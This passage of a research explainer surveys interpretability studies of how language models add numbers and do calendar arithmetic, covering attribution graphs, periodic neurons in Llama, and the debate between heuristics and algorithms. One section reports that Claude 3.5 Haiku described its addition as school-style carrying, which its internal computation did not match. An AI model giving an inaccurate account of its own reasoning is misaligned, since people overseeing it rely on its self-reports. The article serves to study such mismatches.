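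The third case was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. *Polymer* first appeared in 1960, so volume 1 belongs to 1960 and volume 36 to 1995:

1959 + 36 = 1995

The feature is active because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. The attribution graph for this prompt contains five features that the researchers recognised from plain addition. They combine with two groups of features about the journal's founding year, one for years around 1960 and one for years ending in 0.

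Lindsey and colleagues tested this case by replacing the _6 + _9 features with _9 + _9 features. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. Most of the effect passed through the features for the sum, because the lookup features had only a weak direct influence on the answer.

The model therefore uses the lookup feature outside arithmetic prompts, at least in this citation. The two tables are weaker evidence, because the researchers only observed that the feature was active at a suitable place in them. It is also unclear how the model detects that addition is needed and selects the numbers to add when there is no plus sign and, as in the citation, one of the two numbers isn't in the text.

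The reuse may help explain why such features exist. Completing dates and tables correctly reduces a model's training loss, and dates and tables are probably more common than bare sums in much of its training text.

### The model's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got the answer. It described the method children learn at school, saying that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. The researchers made an attribution graph for this longer prompt too, to check that it had not changed the computation. They found the same kinds of features as before, some for a rough estimate of the sum and others for its last digit.

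The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5. But the graph contains no step that carries a 1 or adds 3, 5 and 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method.

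The graph covers only part of the computation, so some carrying could happen elsewhere in the model. But the model's explanation leaves out the rough estimate, which the interventions had shown to affect the sum features. A model's description of how it adds in a single pass is better evidence of what it has read than of how it computes the sum.

### How much the graphs leave out

The transcoder reproduces the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a normalised error of 21.7%. Corrections close this gap exactly on any one prompt, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also explains, but they have no interpretation, and the graph doesn't trace what produced them. Without corrections, errors build up from layer to layer. Barez and colleagues note that a model running entirely on transcoder outputs gives the original's top prediction on only about half of prompts. This was measured on the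 18-layer model, using prompts where that model was right but less than 80% confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text.

The graphs also don't explain the attention weights, so they show what information heads move to the equals sign but not why those heads attend to the two numbers. This probably matters less for 36 + 59 than for the journal citation, where much of the problem is choosing what to add.

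The strength of the interventions also limits the conclusions. Setting a feature to the negative of its normal value changes the model more than removing the feature would. Ameisen and colleagues say they often needed such negative values, and sometimes larger multiples, to change an answer. They suspect that each group of features captures only part of a mechanism, so a weaker change would leave the rest working. That is plausible, but as with the enlarged circles in Goodfire's and Levy and Geva's experiments, we still don't know how much the features matter at their normal strength.

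The researchers relied on their own judgement to name the features and sort them into groups by hand. No automatic method they tried could make all the groupings they needed. Others have since automated parts of this work. *ADAG* (2026) has one language model propose a description for each group and another score it, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a small GPT-5 model to describe and group features in graphs about capital cities. Automation makes the choices repeatable and lets researchers analyse many more graphs, but an automatic label can be wrong for the same reasons as a human one.

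Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Addition is one of the successes, and is unusually easy to check because the operand plots cover every case.

### A lookup table or a circle?

Ameisen and colleagues regard the lookup-table features and the helix as complementary accounts of addition, though the two seem very different. A lookup table stores the result for each pair of digits, while the Clock algorithm uses one rule for all pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how the numbers are represented, and the attribution graphs show the steps of the computation. Both accounts include an exact part based on remainders and a rough part based on magnitude.

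The table may partly be a product of the transcoder. In an August 2025 post on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with few active features, not to preserve the arrangement of the numbers. It could therefore represent ten digits on a circle as ten unrelated features, and a smooth rule for adding angles as a separate feature for each pair of digits.

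In a related GPT-2 example from the post, Goodfire's researchers found features that respond only when the first year in a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" ends in a number close to 11. These features raise the logits of larger numbers and lower those of smaller ones. The post suggests that such narrow features probably result from how transcoders learn. It also notes that each graph records a single calculation, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly give a general method for adding two numbers.

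Anthropic's team similarly calls the lookup-table description "accurate in some sense" but highly inefficient and missing key structure, in an update on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. A transcoder that captured everything a model computes in this form might need an astronomical number of features. The team proposes replacing each MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms, where each component applies a whole transformation to its input and only a few are active at once. One component could in principle handle many pairs of digits.

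The interventions don't show whether the model looks up the result or adds angles, because replacing _6 + _9 with _9 + _9 should change the last digit from 5 to 8 either way.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the contributions of individual neurons, rather than transcoder features, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over the same 10,000 sums. For each of the ten last digits, they found at least one neuron that contributed mainly to sums ending in that digit. Given a random sum that ends in the digit and another that doesn't, the best neuron contributes more to the first between 94% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the digit. Operand plots of these neurons show clean diagonal lines, like those of the "sum = _5" features.

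Neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest that they may track the approximate size of the sum. This would fit the approximate paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team also looked for neurons that track the sum's remainder when divided by each number from 2 to 9, and found one for parity and one, in the last layer, for divisibility by 5. No neuron tracked the remainder mod 3, 7 or 9 much better than chance. Yet Fu and colleagues could read the remainder mod 3 almost perfectly from the embeddings of the closely related Llama 3 8B, so a model can apparently store that remainder without using it to add.

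These results support the features for the sum, but the search did not include neurons for pairs of digits such as 6 and 9, so it is still unknown whether the lookup step exists outside the transcoder. Work on other models gives some reason to think that transcoder features are not pure artefacts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models and found that many of their features are really single neurons. In late layers, these features account for nearly all of the transcoders' success at matching how the MLPs respond to small changes in input. However, the Gemma transcoders work on one layer at a time and may differ from Anthropic's.

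Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit neither account well. One raises the logits of numbers that start with 9. Another raises the logits of numbers that start with 95 and, more weakly, numbers that end with 95. Numbers starting with 9 include 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999, which form neither a single range nor a repeating pattern. A third feature favours "simple numbers", meaning small ones, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. Ameisen and colleagues point out that waves can't describe the features for leading digits, so a helix made of a line and a few circles should miss part of what a model uses.

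## Which neurons add, and do they also serve months, weekdays and hours?

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht and colleagues, identifies 28 neurons that do much of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B, all in the layer 18 MLP. The Goodfire article that draws 17 as a point on four circles summarizes the same work.

Goodfire mainly studied calendar questions, such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, all in one forward pass. The same neurons add 6 and 8 for the prompt "6+8=", and they also help with weekdays and hours. Goodfire suggests that training favours such reuse because a network has a limited number of parameters.

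### The circles for months and weekdays

Months and weekdays have circles of their own, so models might have used a different method to add them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these circles with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time. They grouped features that point in similar directions and looked at the shape each group formed. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months.

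Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 month questions, such as "Four months from January is", and 29 of 49 weekday questions. Mistral got 125 of the month questions and 31 of the weekday questions right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 10 and 8 right, so having them is not enough to answer the questions.

Mistral and Llama use the circles for weekdays and months to work out their answers. Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the token for the starting day or month to another point on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as patching in the whole vector.

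A model that represents the twelve months on a circle could add six months to August by rotation, as in the Clock algorithm. August, the eighth month, sits at 8 × 30 = 240°, and six months add another 180°. The total is 420°, which is 60° once a full turn is subtracted, the angle for February. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer at the last position in Mistral, and suggested that the models might use a Clock or Pizza algorithm.

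Llama 3.1 8B's mistakes gave Feucht and colleagues a reason to doubt that it adds months by rotation. If it did, four months after November should be no harder to work out than four months after January. But on questions about intervals of up to 24 months, the model was always right when the answer fell in the same calendar year and right only 55% of the time when it fell later. The longer intervals explain only part of the gap. Even with intervals of at most 12 months, the reported scores imply that the model correctly answered only about two thirds of the questions that pass December.

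The wording of the question also matters. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave the same model the calendar prompt from Engels and colleagues and took the highest-scoring month as its answer. The model answered 95% of the 144 questions correctly, even though more than half of the 144 go past December, so the errors alone don't rule out rotation.

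### Finding the directions that carry a quantity

Patching a whole vector replaces everything in it, so replacing only the starting month requires knowing which directions carry the month. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for learning those directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this method as patching after a change of coordinates.

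The method starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm. Here the hypothesis has three quantities: a starting month, an interval and an answer. Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If some set of directions carries the starting month, then copying the vector's position along them from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer "December", which is two months after October. The formula for the copying is

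h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

where h₁ and h₂ are the vectors from the two prompts. R is a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Gradient descent adjusts R until the copying produces the predicted answer as often as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score means that every swap has the same effect in the model as in the hypothesised algorithm. Training could find directions that work only on the training pairs, so Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs and tested on 512 others.

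They ran the search separately for each task, at the last position of the prompt, with up to 16 directions. These are the scores around the MLP of layer 18:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Interval, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

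For plain addition, the starting value and the interval are the two numbers being added. They are harder to swap separately than the calendar inputs, perhaps because earlier layers have already begun to mix them.

After the MLP of layer 18, the score for the starting month drops by about 80 points. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs into an answer in this MLP in all four tasks.

Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the month, weekday and hour circles and found them at the starting value's token throughout the network. At the last position, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This is only moderate evidence against rotation, because the probes were limited to the five directions of greatest variation. They might have missed a circle in layer 18, since Engels and colleagues found the answer's circle in Mistral only after subtracting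 what the starting day and the interval could explain.

### Swapping sums and months

A better test is to move information from sums to calendar questions. If layer 18 represents the answer to "six months after August" as 14, then its activations for "6+8=" should produce February when copied into a month question. Feucht and colleagues copied the activations along the answer's directions from sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours. At layer 18, this gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for each of the three. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly.

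Feucht and colleagues distinguished the two theories more sharply by copying activations in the other direction, from month questions into sums. Totals of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, and "Six months after August" made the model answer 14. If the model had rotated around a circle of twelve months, the difference between 3 and 15 would have been lost, because both would be the same point, March.

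The model gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest the model doesn't represent the hundreds in month questions because the totals are always small. The swap never made the model more likely to name a month. This is strong evidence that layer 18 holds an ordinary sum.

The model often computes the right sum even when it names the wrong month. For example, it fails on "twenty months after October". The sum is 10 + 20 = 30, and subtracting 24 leaves 6, so the answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions like this one into addition problems, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of its month errors must therefore arise after the addition, when later layers convert the sum into a month.

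The weekday results are less tidy, perhaps because people disagree about which day comes first. Copying from weekday questions into sums gave totals that were 4 too high if Monday counts as 1, as though Monday were 5. In a separate experiment that set only the last digit, counting Saturday as 0, and so Monday as 2, worked best. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for either numbering. The two numberings agree on last digits, because if Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10 and the next Monday is 12, but this doesn't explain why Monday would be 5.

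### What the calendar circles still do

The calendar circles still matter. The model has to get from August to 8, and experiments by Engels and colleagues show that it reads the starting day or month from the circle. The circle for the answer may also matter near the output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved Llama's activations along the weekday circle at layer 28 of 32, and the most likely answer changed smoothly from one day to the next. When they moved the activations in a straight line instead, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

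Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the same kind of movement at layer 2 hardly changes the model's output near each day but changes it quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle tracks time continuously. But Gupta and colleagues measured shifts of at most 6.3° for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. The model could still use rotation, since the Clock algorithm needs only a separate point for each day.

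### Selecting and removing the 28 neurons

To find the neurons that produce the sum, Feucht and colleagues looked at what each neuron in the layer 18 MLP writes. A neuron always writes along the same direction d, and its activation determines how far. Its score is

(length of the part of d that lies within the answer directions) / (length of d)

A neuron that writes only along the answer directions scores 1. A random direction would score about 0.06, because the search for addition used 16 directions out of 4,096. Feucht and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, passed it for addition. The same threshold selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these, an hours neuron, were among the 28 for addition.

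They then measured accuracy with the 28 neurons set to zero, and again with only the rest of the layer's neurons set to zero. The calendar figures are for intervals of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
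| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. They don't add on their own, because all the other layers remained intact in both experiments. Accuracy without them also stays well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute to the answer.

When only the 28 neurons remained, most addition errors came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues think their threshold probably missed some neurons with long periods, which would help determine the size of a large sum.

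*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* studied the same mechanism using transcoder features. Removing 87 features that write along the answer directions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as removing the 28 neurons. Of these features, 63 closely match individual neurons, and removing only those left accuracy at 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the paper describes them as artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy much more than removing the 63, so the 24 may still contribute when the others are missing.

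### How the neurons multiply

The activity of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls in a regular cycle as the sum increases. The cycles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and Feucht and colleagues sorted the neurons into groups by period. Each group writes along the directions that represent the sum on the circle with the same period. Different groups write in directions at right angles to one another, so they can work in parallel without interfering. The period-100 neurons matter only for plain addition, the only task whose sums exceed 100.

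Llama's gated MLPs let a neuron multiply two values:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here h is the vector entering the MLP, and g and u are the neuron's gate and up weights. The SiLU function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

In one period-5 neuron, the gate value is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up value is high when the interval leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. For the problem "six hours after 15:00", both values are high, and so is their product. The total, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. The neuron resembles the lookup-table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, except that it combines remainders mod 5 instead of last digits.

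In the hours task, the gate weights of 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly one input and the up weights read mainly the other. In the remaining 11, both sets of weights read both inputs. In plain addition, this is true of all 28 neurons, which is consistent with the difficulty of swapping the two numbers separately.

Multiplication is what the Clock algorithm needs. If the gate value were a pure wave in one number's angle α, and the up value a pure wave in the other's angle β, their product would be

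cos α × cos β = ½ cos(α + β) + ½ cos(α − β)

The first term depends on the sum of the angles, as required. The unwanted second term depends on their difference, but several neurons with shifted waves could cancel it out. The formula shows how such a group could add, but the real neurons are less regular, so it doesn't describe exactly how they do it.

### Working out 18 + 4

For the prompt "four hours after 18:00", each group solves a small addition problem of its own:

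| Period | 18 | 4 | Total | Remainder of the total | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 2 | 36° |

Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow. The neuron's output weights set the arrow's direction and its activation sets the length, with a negative activation reversing the arrow. Feucht and colleagues plotted the actual arrows for this prompt, and in each group their sum points towards the correct remainder.

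These four remainders fit 2, 22 and 42 equally well. A circle of period 50 places these numbers far apart, at about 14°, 158° and 302°. Together the circles give 22, which later layers turn into 22:00.

Feucht and colleagues tested the circles directly by changing the sum they represent. They trained probes on plain addition to find the directions for each circle, then used those directions in the calendar tasks. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, moving every circle to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average across prompts, these changes shifted probability to the intended answers.

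However, they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the results varied between prompts. Most changes worked for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". The evidence for the circles is therefore weaker than the evidence from swapping and ablation, which didn't require enlarging anything.

### Why short periods help

The two neurons with period 2 show what short-period circles contribute when the model already has a circle of period 100. One is active when an even number and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. They push the output in opposite directions.

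When Feucht and colleagues set just these two neurons to zero in the month task, probability moved from the correct month to neighbouring months of the wrong parity. If the answer was February, for instance, January and March would gain probability. The model's predictions were still roughly right but less precise.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose each circle scores a candidate answer by the cosine of its angular distance from the correct one:

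| Candidate | Period 100 | Period 2 | Period 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Off by 1 | 0.998 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Off by 2 | 0.992 | 1 | −0.81 | 1.18 |

The period-100 circle barely distinguishes the three candidates. Parity rules out an error of 1 but not an error of 2, which the period-5 circle rules out. This supports Goodfire's guess that the short circles make up for the imprecision of the long ones.

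### Other models and explicit remainders

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, and only questions that count forwards. Haim and McNamee offer limited evidence about other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, changing the starting month affected the model's answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the representation of the answer did so mainly in the last third. All three models thus switch fairly abruptly from handling the inputs to handling the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether Mistral and Qwen compute an ordinary sum in between.

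It is also unclear how Llama converts 14 into February. It doesn't seem to apply a general procedure for finding remainders, because it does badly when asked for them directly. Feucht and colleagues gave it 1,000 questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?", with numbers up to 200 and divisors from 2 to 100. Accuracy was low for most divisors, including 7, 12 and 24. It was still lower than on the calendar questions when the researchers limited the sums to the same range. Engels and colleagues had already found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B could work out weekdays but not answer "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

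The model may instead have learned which month goes with each number. In text, 2 often appears with February, but 14 and 26 rarely do. This explanation would fit the model's accuracy on month questions, which was 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24, and 31% for larger ones.

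## Do models add by one algorithm or by many heuristics?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general procedure. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the logits of suitable answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models use an algorithm, the Clock. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

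### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues also studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, and report the most detailed results for 8B. They gave the models short prompts such as "226-68=", with numbers up to 300 and all four basic operations. To find which components matter, they patched them one at a time on prompts that the model answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers are enough to preserve most of the correct answer's logit.

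The researchers looked at when these neurons were active and sorted the patterns into five families:

| Family | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | results from 150 to 180, in subtraction |
| Modulo | a number or the result has a certain remainder | results divisible by 5, in multiplication |
| Pattern | the digits fit a template | results with a 6 in the tens place, in addition |
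| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | prompts such as "68-68=", where the neuron raises the logit of 0 |
| Multi-result | the result is one of a few unrelated numbers | 1, 2, 7 or 8, in division |

A program then assigned the labels. Suppose the label is "result divisible by 5" and k prompts have such a result. The program takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and applies the label if at least 60% of them have a result divisible by 5. For labels about the result, like this one, the program first multiplies the neuron's activation by the logit that the neuron's output gives to the right answer. In each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons received at least one label.

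This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a neuron can score well on some labels by chance. About half of all sums are even, so a neuron unrelated to parity would score around 50% for "even result", compared with about 1% for "ends in 64". The program also tries many labels. The modulo family alone covers 83 remainders, and each can apply to either number or to the result.

The ablations are better evidence that the labels are meaningful. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons with one label, accuracy on prompts that fit the label fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. They then removed, for each prompt, neurons whose labels fit it. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of important neurons with unrelated labels. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero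 in the finished model and at every earlier stage of training they tested.

### The same neuron in both accounts

The two accounts conflict less than their names suggest. A neuron that is active only when the result s is divisible by 5 follows a simple rule, but we can also write that rule as a sum of waves:

activation = 1/5 + (2/5) cos(2πs/5) + (2/5) cos(4πs/5)

This equals 1 when s is a multiple of 5 and 0 for every other whole number. The two waves have periods of 5 and 2.5, which are among the periods that Zhou and colleagues found in models' outputs. Conversely, five such neurons, one for each remainder after division by 5, can produce a circle if each writes in its own direction, 72° from the next. The 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B work roughly like this.

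The labelling method can't distinguish a neuron that follows a rule from one whose activation is a wave. A neuron whose activation is a smooth cosine of period 5 is most active on multiples of 5, so it gets the same label as a neuron that detects multiples of 5. Similarly, a neuron whose activation is a wave of period 100 that peaks between 64 and 65 gets the label "6 in the tens place". One real neuron with that label, in layer 31 of Llama 3 8B, most strongly raises the logits of numbers ending in 63 or 64.

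Kantamneni and Tegmark's results on GPT-J show the same overlap. The neurons that affect the logits most directly each raise and lower the logits of possible answers in a repeating pattern, often with the same period as the strongest wave in the neuron's input. Nikankin and colleagues would call such neurons heuristics. However, the repeating patterns are too irregular for a simple sine or cosine to describe well.

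In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) count the labels. They gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, and applied the labelling method to neurons that mattered in all three formats. For symbolic addition in the 8B model, 72% of the labels concern remainders or digit patterns and 27% concern ranges. Most digit patterns are also periodic, repeating every 10 or 100 numbers unless they specify the hundreds digit. The labels therefore mostly describe remainders and magnitude, the same two kinds of information that the helix represents.

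The labels are only rough descriptions. Among the labelled addition neurons in the 8B model, 54% belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats, compared with 20% to 25% for the other operations. But the same neurons do deliver the answer in each format. When the model failed on a sum written in symbols but solved it as code or a word problem, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures. This doesn't show how the model computes the answer, because the copied activations already favour the right one.

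Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues expect an algorithm to work reliably on all inputs, so they treat Llama 3 8B's mistakes as a sign that it doesn't have one. But a model that adds angles imprecisely would also make mistakes. Their word "bag" also suggests that the order of the heuristics doesn't matter, but some of the neurons they studied respond to a single number and seem to prepare information for later layers. The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku show an order more clearly, since the lookup-table features come before the features for the sum.

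A model may also use more than one method. In a blog post about their paper, Kantamneni and Tegmark say models likely use "multiple algorithms coupled together". *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) similarly notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

There is still the factual question of whether a model has one rule that works for every pair of last digits, such as adding angles, or has learned a separate entry for each pair.

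### What would separate the accounts?

**Unseen combinations.** Nanda and colleagues' small networks solved pairs they had not been trained on, as we would expect if they had learned a general rule. A similar test for a language model would require control over its training data, so that researchers could, for example, remove every sum in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A model that adds angles should still get the last digit right, because it can learn the rotation from other pairs, while a model that needs a separate entry for 6 and 9 should fail on those sums in particular.

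Accuracy on larger numbers is a weaker test because either method could produce a decline. A model's heuristics might cover common numbers better, or a model that used the Clock might have a bias toward smaller answers, as GPT-J does.

**Removing one neuron or a whole period.** Suppose five neurons represent the sum's remainder mod 5, and each writes an arrow in its own direction, as above. The effect of removing the neuron for multiples of 5 depends on whether the neurons follow all-or-nothing rules or smooth waves:

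| Remainder of the sum | All-or-nothing neurons | Smooth waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the total arrow disappears | it becomes 40% shorter but keeps its direction |
| 1 or 4 | no change | it turns by about 7° |
| 2 or 3 | no change | it turns by about 14° |

In both cases the damage is greatest for multiples of 5. Nikankin and colleagues found this pattern when they removed neurons by label, so their result is consistent with both. The smooth waves are more robust, since an arrow would have to turn more than 36° to point closer to a wrong remainder. Removing all five neurons would erase the remainder mod 5 for every sum in either case. We can therefore better distinguish the two cases by removing a single neuron and measuring how the damage spreads across the other remainders.

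Neither team predicted which sums a model would get wrong. After seeing GPT-J's errors, Kantamneni and Tegmark suggested that the model misreads the finished helix.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether models fail when too few heuristics apply. They compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the prompts it answered incorrectly. The neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer on those prompts, but this is close to restating that the model got them wrong, so it doesn't explain much.

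A stronger test would use the fitted neurons to predict the model's answer to each new sum, including its mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas for GPT-J's neurons are specific enough for this. The heuristic labels don't include how active each neuron is when its pattern applies, so researchers would have to specify that first.

### Where the findings differ

The studies disagree about which components do the remainder arithmetic. When Zhou and colleagues filtered out short waves in GPT-2-XL, the results suggested that attention does it. Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Nikankin and colleagues, conclude that the MLPs do most of the computing. In Llama 3 8B, one important head copies from the first number, another from the operator and a third from the second number. Nikankin and colleagues blocked earlier tokens from influencing those positions, and performance did not change, so the heads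 must be carrying information about single tokens rather than partly finished answers.

These results are compatible if attention carries remainders to the MLPs, which then compute with them. In that case, removing short waves from attention could stop the last digits from reaching the equals sign. Attention can also pass on a finished result, as five late heads in GPT-J do. Such a head would make answers with the right last digit more likely without having computed that digit. GPT-2-XL may still differ from the other models, since Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on addition.

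It is also unclear how much patterns outside the helix matter, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for answers that start with 9. Nikankin and colleagues could not have found "starts with 9" as a single pattern, because their method treats every number as three digits, so 9, 95 and 950 become 009, 095 and 950. They did find neurons with periods that the helix lacks. The ten numbers that one multiplication neuron promotes most strongly are all multiples of 13, such as 585 and 936.

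Special cases seem rare in addition, at least among the patterns the method can detect. Naganna and colleagues found no neurons for identical operands in symbolic addition, and only a few such labels in code and word problems. Division may depend more on special cases, since it is the only operation for which Nikankin and colleagues used the multi-result family. The helix also did worse than PCA on GPT-J's division and multiplication tasks, so the Clock may describe addition but not arithmetic in general.

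The studies also differ in how much of the model's behaviour they reproduce:

| Study and model | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | number vectors replaced by a fitted helix | 86% of the effect on the answer's logit |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | important neurons' inputs replaced by fitted waves | about 75% of their performance |
| Nikankin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | only the selected heads and all MLPs left active | 96% of the correct answer's logit, on a normalised scale |
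| Juan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | the 11 most wave-like answer directions swapped | 84% of the effect of swapping all 16 |
| Juan and colleagues, Gemma 4 12B | the 11 most wave-like answer directions swapped | 23% of the effect of swapping all 22 |

The 96% was measured with the components' real activations, so it is not comparable with the figures for GPT-J. It shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right parts of the model, but not that their labels describe those parts well. A comparable test of the heuristics would replace each neuron with an exact version of its rule and count how many sums the model still solves.

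### An answer format shared by text and images

Juan and colleagues' results on Gemma are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the Clock. Gemma's activations arrange answers around a circle by their last digit, but the directions that best match the waves have little effect by themselves. The other 11 directions have even less, about 7% of the full effect, so most of the effect requires both sets. Moving activations directly along the waves to change the answer made the intended number the most likely answer 52% of the time in Llama, but only about 5% of the time in Gemma, which is close to chance.

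Their main experiment asks whether Gemma represents an answer in the same way however it gets there. They gave it additions and subtractions, either as text or as pictures of the written problem, with answers from 0 to 99. For each of the four combinations, they used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions at layer 43 of 48 that control the answer. They then tested whether the directions from one combination worked in another:

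- Between addition and subtraction in the same medium, the borrowed directions had 77% of the effect of the native ones.
- Between text and images, with the same operation, they had 53%.
- After a single rotation and rescaling, the figure for text and images rose to 91%.

Gemma therefore represents answers from text and images with nearly the same geometry, but in different directions of the residual stream.

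This geometry affects the digit after the next one as well. Juan and colleagues divided each set of 22 directions into nine that control the digit Gemma is about to write and 13 that have little influence on it. They then set the nine to represent 52 and the 13 to represent 57. Gemma still wrote 5 first, but its second digit tended to be 7 instead of 2. Across many such pairs, the second digit represented by the 13 directions became the most likely one 78% of the time. The model must therefore have information about the second digit before it writes the first.

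Many separate heuristics could produce answers in a shared format. In Llama 3 8B, the sets of neurons important for any two operations overlap by only 54% on average, but different neurons could still write their results in the same form. Layer 43 is also too late to show how Gemma gets the answer, because probes can already read the answer from around layer 35. Researchers would need to study earlier layers than that to find out whether Gemma adds angles or looks up pairs of digits.

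## What happens when a number is longer than one token?

555 + 444 is 999, but 555 + 445 is 1,000, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. Someone adding on paper works from right to left and finds the carries along the way, but a language model writes the answer from left to right. If its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, the model has to choose between 9 and 1 before it writes any other digit.

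Most of the mechanisms described so far avoid this problem because the whole answer fits into one token. Models such as Gemma, Mistral and Qwen need more than one token for any sum above 9, and Llama 3 needs more than one for sums above 999.

### How much of the answer does one pass need?

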